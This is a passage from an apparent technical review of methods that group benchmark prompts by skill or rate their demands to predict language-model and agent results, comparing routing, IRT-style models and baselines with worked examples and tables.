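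### Consistent results within a group

To check whether models behave consistently within a group, an evaluator can split its prompts at random into two halves and calculate each model's relative advantage on each half:

advantage = model's score on the half − model's overall score − average score of all models on the half + average overall score of all models.

This removes the effects of the model's general ability and the prompts' difficulty. In the invented result matrix, model A scores 100% on calculation and 67% overall, while the three models average 67% on calculation and 72% overall. Model A's advantage on the whole calculation group is therefore 100 − 67 − 67 + 72 ≈ 39 points. Model B's is −28 and model C's is −11.

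If a group is real, models with an advantage on one half of its prompts should also tend to have one on the other half. The evaluator should repeat the test with random groups of the same size and benchmark mix. If the random groups do equally well, the labels add no information beyond each prompt's source benchmark.

### Readable groups that didn't help

Groups can look convincing but be of little use for prediction. *Automating SKILL.md Generation for Computer-Using Agents via Interaction Trajectory Mining* (Hao and Li, 2026) grouped 8,290 segments of computer use, such as editing a document or organising files. The segments came from 2,000 synthetic recordings with 12 known skills.

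Five of the eight clusters had a **purity** of at least 0.95, meaning at least 95% of their segments belonged to a single skill. But these five contained only 40% of the segments. Another 57% fell into two mixed clusters with purities of 0.28 and 0.46. Eight clusters are also too few to separate 12 skills, and eight was the smallest number the researchers tried.

The synthetic data made some clusters easy to find. All 2,803 segments in the document-editing cluster followed the same sequence of clicking, selecting, typing, formatting and saving, with or without a scroll at the end.

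Hao and Li then tried to predict which skill would come next in a recording. Always guessing the most common skill was right 34.9% of the time. Two small networks that used the clusters' embeddings scored 23.3% and 34.6%, and a language model trained with the skill labels scored 20.5%.

The researchers caution that this was not a controlled comparison, because the methods differed in their inputs, model types and training. The poor result may therefore not be due to the clusters. One possible cause is that the method ignored the order of actions within a segment, which can matter because, for example, copying has to come before pasting. For benchmark prompts, the equivalent of guessing the most common skill is predicting from a model's overall score or its score on each benchmark. Skill groups should have to predict performance better than both of these baselines.

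### Warning signs

- One group contains a large share of the prompts. SkillEval's group for the truthfulness of nested statements has 1,880 of the 9,523 prompts, including a question about cause and effect.
- Many prompts end up in "other", or in a group with a name such as "problem solving" that would fit almost any prompt.
- Two groups have nearly the same name. An evaluator should read some prompts from both before merging them, because, as *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) points out, similarly worded skills may require different procedures.
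- Almost all of a group's prompts come from one benchmark. In four groups that Arda and colleagues present as examples, a single benchmark supplied between 91% and 99% of the prompts.
- Many groups contain only a handful of prompts.
- A group's prompts share a template, a passage or an answer format, which could explain the results as well as a shared skill.
- A model's weakest group changes when the evaluator reruns the labelling or removes a few prompts.
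- The models rank in the same order on every group, so the groups add little to the overall score.

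## Predicting results on unseen prompts

The simplest way to predict a model's result on a new prompt is to use the model's average score in the prompt's group. The evaluator needs only those averages and a rule for assigning new prompts to groups, such as choosing the group with the nearest centre.

### What groups can gain

Suppose a benchmark has two groups of equal size, and a model solves 90% of the prompts in one and 50% in the other, for an overall accuracy of 70%. Evaluators often score predictions by their **mean squared error**, which is the average over the prompts of the squared difference between the predicted chance of success and the actual result (1 or 0). If a model solves a share *p* of some prompts and the evaluator predicts *p* for each, the error is *p*(1 − *p*).

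- Predicting 70% for every prompt gives 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.
- Predicting each group's average gives (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5)/2 = 0.17.

The gain of 0.04 equals the variance between the group averages, since each average is 0.2 away from the overall accuracy and 0.2² = 0.04. The gain equals this variance for any grouping if the evaluator knows the true averages. Groups with sensible names therefore barely improve the predictions if the model scores about the same on all of them.

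The gain also shrinks quickly as the averages move closer together. With averages of 80% and 60% instead of 90% and 50%, the gain falls from 0.04 to 0.01 and the AUC falls from about 74% to 62%, even though the evaluator places every prompt correctly in both cases.

### What small groups lose

In practice the evaluator has to estimate each average from a limited number of prompts. If *B* is the variance between the true group averages, *W* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) within the groups, and each group has *n* prompts with known results, then

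net gain ≈ *B* − *W*/*n*.

Suppose overall accuracy is 70% and the groups' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points. Then *B* is 0.01 and *W* is 0.20:

| Prompts per group | Loss from noise | Net gain | Net gain with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.020 | −0.010 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 50 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| 200 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

With ten prompts per group, the group averages predict worse than the overall accuracy does. Pooling prevents this by moving each group's average towards the overall accuracy. The best value of *k* in the pooling formula is *W*/*B*, which is 20 here. The gain is then *B* × *n*/(*n* + *k*), so groups of ten get only a third of the possible gain.

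### Routing to models released later

Group averages can also guide the choice of a model. Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference*, describe a method known as UniRoute that can route prompts to models it has never seen in training:

1. K-means divides a large set of prompts into groups by their embeddings. This step doesn't use any model's answers.
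2. A new model answers a smaller set of prompts. Its error rate in each group becomes its description, so 50 groups give 50 numbers.
3. For each incoming prompt, the router finds the nearest group centre and picks the model with the lowest value of (error rate in that group) + λ × cost.

The constant λ reflects how much the user cares about cost. Suppose a small model costs 1 unit per prompt and fails on 10% of calculation prompts and 60% of recall prompts, while a large model costs 10 units and fails on 5% and 30%. With λ = 0.02, the small model's values are 0.12 for calculation and 0.62 for recall, and the large model's are 0.25 and 0.50. The router picks the model with the lower value, so it sends calculation prompts to the small model and recall prompts to the large one.

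The main test used EmbedLLM, a collection of 112 models' answers to questions from ten benchmarks. The researchers built the router with a random two thirds of the models and tested it on the rest, using new questions. It nearly matched a router trained on every model's results. Over a wide range of budgets, it also beat a version with one group, which ignores the prompt and chooses models by overall accuracy and cost.

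A nearest-neighbour router, which averages a model's results on the most similar prompts, did worse than UniRoute. It could use only the small set of prompts that the new models had answered, whereas UniRoute formed its groups from a set six times as large.

Jitkrittum and colleagues also prove a limit on how far UniRoute can fall short of an ideal router. The limit depends on the gap between a model's chance of failing a particular prompt and its error rate in the prompt's group. The theorem gives the limit as the average over prompts of the largest such gap, but the proof supports only twice that amount. Either version is too loose to use as a forecast. A model that always gives the same answer to a prompt has either a 0% or a 100% chance of failing it, so if its group error rate is 30%, the gap is 30 or 70 percentage points.

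A further test changed the kind of prompt. The researchers built routers from Chatbot Arena conversations and tested them on EmbedLLM's questions, this time with 26 models that appear in both collections:

| Router | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| One group | 51.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 52.1% |
| Groups from embeddings | 54.5% |
| Groups from seven difficulty attributes | 55.8% |

The router in the last row replaces the 768-number embedding with seven yes-or-no attributes related to difficulty, which a language model had assigned to the training prompts. These attributes carried over to new prompts better than the embedding did. This router was the only one to match the most accurate single model, though a user with unfamiliar prompts wouldn't know in advance which model that was.

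### Skill or difficulty?

Groups can predict well simply because some of them are harder for every model. Compare two invented groupings, each with two groups and two models:

| Grouping | Model | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | X | 90% | 50% |
| First | Y | 80% | 40% |
| Second | X | 90% | 50% |
| Second | Y | 50% | 90% |

Both groupings reduce the error in predicting X's results from 0.21 to 0.17. In the first grouping, X scores ten points higher than Y in every group, and group 2 is harder for both models. In the second, the groups are equally hard on average, so the whole reduction in error comes from the models doing well on different groups. Only the second grouping shows a weakness particular to X or helps a user choose between X and Y.

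Four baselines help to tell the two cases apart:

- **Overall accuracy** predicts the same chance for every prompt. Any useful grouping should beat it.
- **Difficulty alone** uses the other models' average in the group, adjusted for the model's overall level. If this predicts as well as the model's own group average, the groups measure only difficulty.
- **Source benchmark** uses the model's average on the benchmark that the prompt comes from. Groups that can't beat it have found nothing new within benchmarks.
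- **Nearest neighbours** uses the model's results on the most similar prompts. If it does as well, dividing the prompts into groups was unnecessary for prediction.

EmbedLLM shows how much difficulty can explain. *JE-IRT* reports how often several simple methods correctly predict whether a model will answer a question correctly:

| What the method uses | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| The most common result overall | 63.40% |
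| The most common result for each model | 63.59% |
| The most common result for each benchmark | 71.09% |
| Results on similar questions | 71.52% |
| 252 learned numbers per model | 74.09% |

The third method makes the same prediction for all 112 models, yet it achieves 7.7 of the 10.7 points that the most elaborate method gains over the first. The table understates how much the models differ. Most results are failures, so knowing the model changes the prediction only for the few models that solve more than half of the questions. But the pattern agrees with SkillEval, where fitting a profile to a new model barely improved on the average profile.

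### Structure within difficulty bands

*Learning More from Less* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts of equal difficulty can still differ in ways that are visible inside a model. The paper studies **benchmark compression**, which estimates a model's score on a whole benchmark from a few well-chosen prompts.

RepCore takes the activations of ten models at the end of their answers. A neural network converts each model's activations on each prompt to 32 numbers and learns to predict from them whether the answer was correct. RepCore averages these numbers over the ten models, clusters the prompts by these averages, and picks the most central prompt from each cluster.

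The researchers examined the 32 numbers on the reasoning benchmark BBH, whose 6,511 prompts come with subtask labels. Their main direction of variation correlated with difficulty at about 0.46. The numbers also differed strongly between subtasks, with an effect size of about 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. To check whether this was because some subtasks are harder than others, the researchers divided the prompts into 20 bands of similar difficulty and repeated the analysis within each band. The effect size was 0.54 for subtasks and about 0.20 for broader types of ability.

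The finding shows that the representations contain information about more than difficulty, but not that different models succeed on different subtasks. Activations also reflect a prompt's subject and format, which would vary between subtasks even if the subtasks were equally hard for every model.

The gain in prediction was much smaller. With 30 BBH prompts, the model ranking from RepCore's estimated scores had a correlation of 0.870 with the true ranking, compared with 0.852 for 30 random prompts and 0.857 for prompts chosen by the main direction of variation alone.

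RepCore also uses the extra structure only to choose prompts. It estimates a new model's results on the remaining prompts by fitting a line that relates the model's results to the average success of the ten original models, so the estimate depends only on prompt difficulty. Using the ten models' separate results instead ranked the new models less reliably. Ten models are probably too few to show which prompts favour which kind of model.

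### Rating demands instead of forming groups

The main alternative to grouping prompts by skill is to measure their difficulty directly, on several scales. Zhou and colleagues do this with ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a set of rated prompts covering 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks.

Each of the 18 scales has a rubric that defines levels from 0 to 5 and above, with three example prompts per level. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a prompt is and how much material it contains. Putting ten easy sums in one question, for example, makes a mistake more likely even though the arithmetic is no harder.

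In the Sally–Anne test, the solver must work out where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. The prompt might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A skill label would record only that the prompt requires modelling other minds, while the rating also records how much of that skill it demands.

The researchers define a model's ability on a scale as the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. To keep other demands from distorting the estimate, they calculate the success rate at each level using only prompts whose other demands are no higher than that level. Unlike an ability estimated with item response theory, this estimate doesn't depend on other models' results. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a prompt demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because the prompt demands more than its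 ability on the second scale.

For the actual predictions, the researchers used the ratings to train a **random forest**, which averages the output of many decision trees, for each of the 15 models. They compared it with a random forest that used word embeddings and with a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B that read the question. *Nature* published the study in 2026, and the 2025 preprint gives these average AUCs:

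| Held out | Demand ratings | Embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 83.9% | 80.5% | 84.0% |
| Tasks | 81.0% | 74.0% | 78.8% |
| Benchmarks | 74.7% | 48.0% | 69.2% |

Predictions based on the demand ratings had no advantage over the fine-tuned model's on new prompts from familiar tasks, but they lost less accuracy as the prompts became less familiar. On held-out benchmarks, the predicted chances of success differed from the actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average with the demand ratings, compared with 12 with the fine-tuned model.

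The embedding baseline was weak because it averaged the embeddings of a question's words, ignoring their order. The fine-tuned model is the fairer comparison. It took 300 GPU-hours for each evaluated model, while the random forest took four seconds once the ratings existed. A language model made almost 290,000 judgments to produce the ratings, but an evaluator can reuse the ratings for every new model.

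The averages also hide a difference between types of model:

| Model | Ratings, held-out prompts | Ratings, held-out benchmarks | Fine-tuned Llama, held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 82.6% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 87.0% | 81.8% | 71.2% |
| o1-mini | 86.0% | 72.8% | 68.4% |
| o1 | 85.3% | 71.0% | 70.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 84.1% | 70.3% | 69.6% |

The last three models reason at length before answering. The ratings predicted their results on new benchmarks much less well, and for two of the three the lead over the fine-tuned model almost disappeared. This matters because most leading models released since then also reason at length. Zhou and colleagues attribute the general decline on new benchmarks mainly to gaps in the training data, which has few prompts hard enough to challenge the best models and lacks many combinations of demands.

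Although the ratings cover 18 scales, they may predict well mainly because they measure difficulty in general. The researchers found that using only six of the scales gave comparable results. A useful further test would be to predict each model's results from the other models' average success on prompts with the same ratings.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a study of AI systems' propensities, has since used the same rated prompts. Work on agents has tested the general approach more strictly.

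### Agent tasks in 2026

Predictions are especially valuable for agents because agents are expensive to test. An agent combines a language model with a **scaffold**, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a cost of $350 to $500 for one run of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems.

They predict success from one ability for the model, one for the scaffold, and one difficulty for the task:

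P(success) = σ(θ of the model + θ of the scaffold − difficulty).

If a model with an ability of 1 runs in a scaffold with an ability of 0.5, its chance of solving a task of difficulty 1 is σ(0.5), or 62%. Adding the two abilities lets the researchers combine leaderboards that share few complete agents but many models and scaffolds.

For a task that no agent has tried, they estimate the difficulty in two ways. A language model rates the task on 15 features, such as how much specialist knowledge it needs, and another model produces an embedding. A linear formula then converts the ratings, the embedding or both to a difficulty. The baseline predicts each agent's average success rate for every task. These are the AUCs on held-out tasks:

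| Benchmark | Baseline | Ratings | Ratings and embedding | Difficulty known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.8% | 84.0% | 84.1% | 94.5% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 65.6% | 74.3% | 76.3% | 91.8% |
| GSO (speeding up programs) | 71.8% | 77.8% | 78.7% | 91.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 73.2% | 79.4% | 79.2% | 93.2% |

The last column comes from an ordinary IRT model fitted to all the results, including the hidden ones, so it is an upper limit and not a real prediction. The high limit suggests that a single overall ability per agent predicts results fairly well once the difficulty of each task is known. Better estimates of difficulty would probably improve these predictions more than adding separate skills would.

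Results on tasks with known difficulty support this. For a new combination of a familiar model and a familiar scaffold, using each task's average success rate as the prediction gave an AUC of 85.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Adding the abilities of the model and the scaffold raised it to 93.0%.

The predictions for new tasks relied on ratings from a model that could read each task's description, its reference solution, the tests that check the agent's work, and information about the existing code. On SWE-bench Verified, predictions had an AUC of 78.6% when the ratings used the description alone and 84.5% when they used all four sources. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the extra sources added only one point. A benchmark designer has this material before any agent attempts the tasks, but someone choosing an agent for real work has no reference solution.

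The researchers also held out whole benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, predictions from the ratings had an AUC of 69.6%, compared with 66.7% for embeddings and 57.1% for the baseline. On GSO, the figures were 74.3%, 72.4% and 63.7%. Ratings again predicted results better than embeddings, though by a much smaller margin than in ADeLe, and adding the embedding to the ratings made the predictions worse. The researchers treat these predictions as a rough first estimate for a designer to refine once some agents have tried the tasks.

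### Continuous dimensions from text

Another alternative to groups gives each prompt a position on several continuous scales and learns those scales from results. The contextual IRT model that Shang and colleagues published in August 2026 predicts

P(correct) = σ(α + **u** · φ(**e**)).

Here α is the model's overall level on one set of questions, **u** lists its strengths on several dimensions, and **e** is the question's embedding. The function φ is a small neural network that converts the embedding into the question's values on the same dimensions.

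Suppose a model has α = 0.5 and strengths of 1 and −1. If φ gives P2, the hydrogen question, values of 0.8 and −0.2, the sum is 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.5, and the predicted chance of a correct answer is 82%. If φ gives P4, the tungsten question, values of −0.6 and 0.9, the sum is −1 and the chance is 27%. The researchers first estimate the training questions' values from the results alone, then train φ to predict those values from the questions' text. The trained φ can then assign values to a question that no model has answered.

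On held-out questions from the same set, this model consistently outperformed both the models' average scores and an IRT model with a single difficulty per question at predicting which models would solve a question. Its results against separate regressions for each model on the same embeddings varied from set to set, so the shared dimensions are not clearly necessary for prediction.

The paper summarises the AUCs by their 90th percentile, the value that only the best tenth exceed, so its figures describe unusually good cases. These figures can also be high by chance, especially when each AUC is based on few results. If ten models solve a question and ten fail it, random predictions would have an AUC above about 67% on a tenth of such questions. If a model solves 200 questions and fails 200, random predictions would have an AUC above only about 54% for a tenth of such models.

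This may partly explain why the predictions seemed to carry over to new sets better when they ranked models on one question than when they ranked questions for one model. Another likely reason is that a strong model tends to outscore a weak one on any set, so α alone can produce a reasonable ranking of models.

*JE-IRT* gives the dimensions a geometric meaning. Each model and each question is an arrow in the same space, and

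P(correct) = σ(projection of the model's arrow on the question's direction − length of the question's arrow).

The direction of a question's vector represents what the question is about, and the vector's length represents its difficulty. For example, a question at (2, 0) points along the first axis. A model at (3, 1) has a projection of 3 on that axis, so its chance of answering correctly is σ(3 − 2) = 73%. A question at (0, 2) is equally hard but points along the second axis, where the model's projection is 1, so the chance is σ(1 − 2) = 27%.

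A text encoder and a small network calculate each question's vector from its wording. On new EmbedLLM questions, the method predicted results more accurately than all five methods in the earlier table, including the one with 252 numbers per model. With its better encoder, it needed only 16 dimensions to beat them, although its accuracy peaked at around 256.

Much of this predictive accuracy again comes from question difficulty. The length of a question's arrow is the same for every model, yet it separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of 73% to 77%.

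The directions carry some information about skills. The researchers used three mathematics subjects from MMLU to define an arithmetic direction, then looked for other questions that matched it. One match was a virology question about calculating a disease's prevalence, which requires division and little knowledge of viruses. With ordinary embeddings, the closest matches often contained numbers but required no calculation.

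To add a new model, the method fits one vector for that model and leaves the questions' vectors unchanged. For ten models held out of the initial training, a tenth of the usual training data gave accuracy within half a point of training on all the models together. The method also worked for six newer models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B. With one encoder, predictions were 73.5% correct using 1% of the data and 75.4% correct using all of it. With the other encoder, they were only 63.2% correct using 1% of the data.

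The researchers also used the predictions to choose a model for each question. The chosen models answered 65.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 55.6% for the best single model and 62.0% for the best model on each benchmark. Knowing only which benchmark each question came from was therefore enough to get two thirds of the gain over the best single model. Real requests don't come from benchmarks, so a router often lacks this information.

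### The main tests side by side

| Method | Held out | Known about the test prompt | Baseline | Result compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-slices | One prompt at a time | Skills from a worked solution | Best single model | Routing accuracy on MMLU-Pro: 62.9%, 59.5% |
| EvalTree (retest) | Half the prompts | Its branch of the tree | Model's overall accuracy | Accuracy on weak groups 5.9 points lower |
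| ECC | 20% of prompts | Text | One ranking of the models | Loss 1% to 12% lower |
| ECC | 20% of prompts | Text and one comparison | One ranking of the models | Loss 21% to 31% lower |
| SkillEval | 20% of prompts | Text and skill labels | IRTNet's unnamed dimensions | AUC: 72.2%, 75.4% |
| UniRoute | A different collection | Text | One group | Routing accuracy: 54.5%, 51.9% |
| RepCore | Models | Results of ten other models | Random choice of 30 prompts | Rank correlation on BBH: 0.870, 0.852 |
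| ADeLe | Whole benchmarks | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | AUC: 74.7%, 69.2% |
| Agent Psychometrics | Tasks in SWE-bench Verified | Description, solution, tests and code | Agent's average | AUC: 84.1%, 71.8% |
| Agent Psychometrics | All of SWE-bench Pro | Description, solution, tests and code | Model's average | AUC: 69.6%, 57.1% |
| Contextual IRT | 20% of questions | Text | Model's average | Consistently higher AUC |
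| JE-IRT | Questions | Text | Best model on each benchmark | Routing accuracy: 65.2%, 62.0% |

When the last column gives two figures, the first is the method's. Ranking the methods by these figures would be a mistake, even when the figures use the same measure.

ADeLe's AUC of 83.9% on held-out prompts and the agent study's 84.1% on SWE-bench Verified have different baselines. ADeLe calculates AUC separately for each model, so predicting a model's average for every prompt would score 50%. The same kind of prediction scored 71.8% on SWE-bench Verified, because that AUC also measures how well a predictor separates strong agents from weak ones. ADeLe's result is therefore 33.9 points above its baseline, and the agent study's is 12.3 points above.

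The data also limit how well any method can predict results. Results are easy to predict on a benchmark that mixes trivial prompts with nearly impossible ones, as the two-group example showed. Similarly, including both tiny and leading models raises any AUC that compares models.

Routing accuracy depends on which models are available. If one model is best at everything, even perfect predictions can't improve on always choosing it. A small gain from routing may therefore reflect the set of models rather than the quality of the groups.

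The methods are also given different information about the test prompt. ECC's two rows differ only in whether two models have already answered the prompt, and this difference accounts for most of the gain in the second row. To compare methods fairly, an evaluator would have to run them on the same result matrix, hide the same prompts, and give each method the same information about those prompts.
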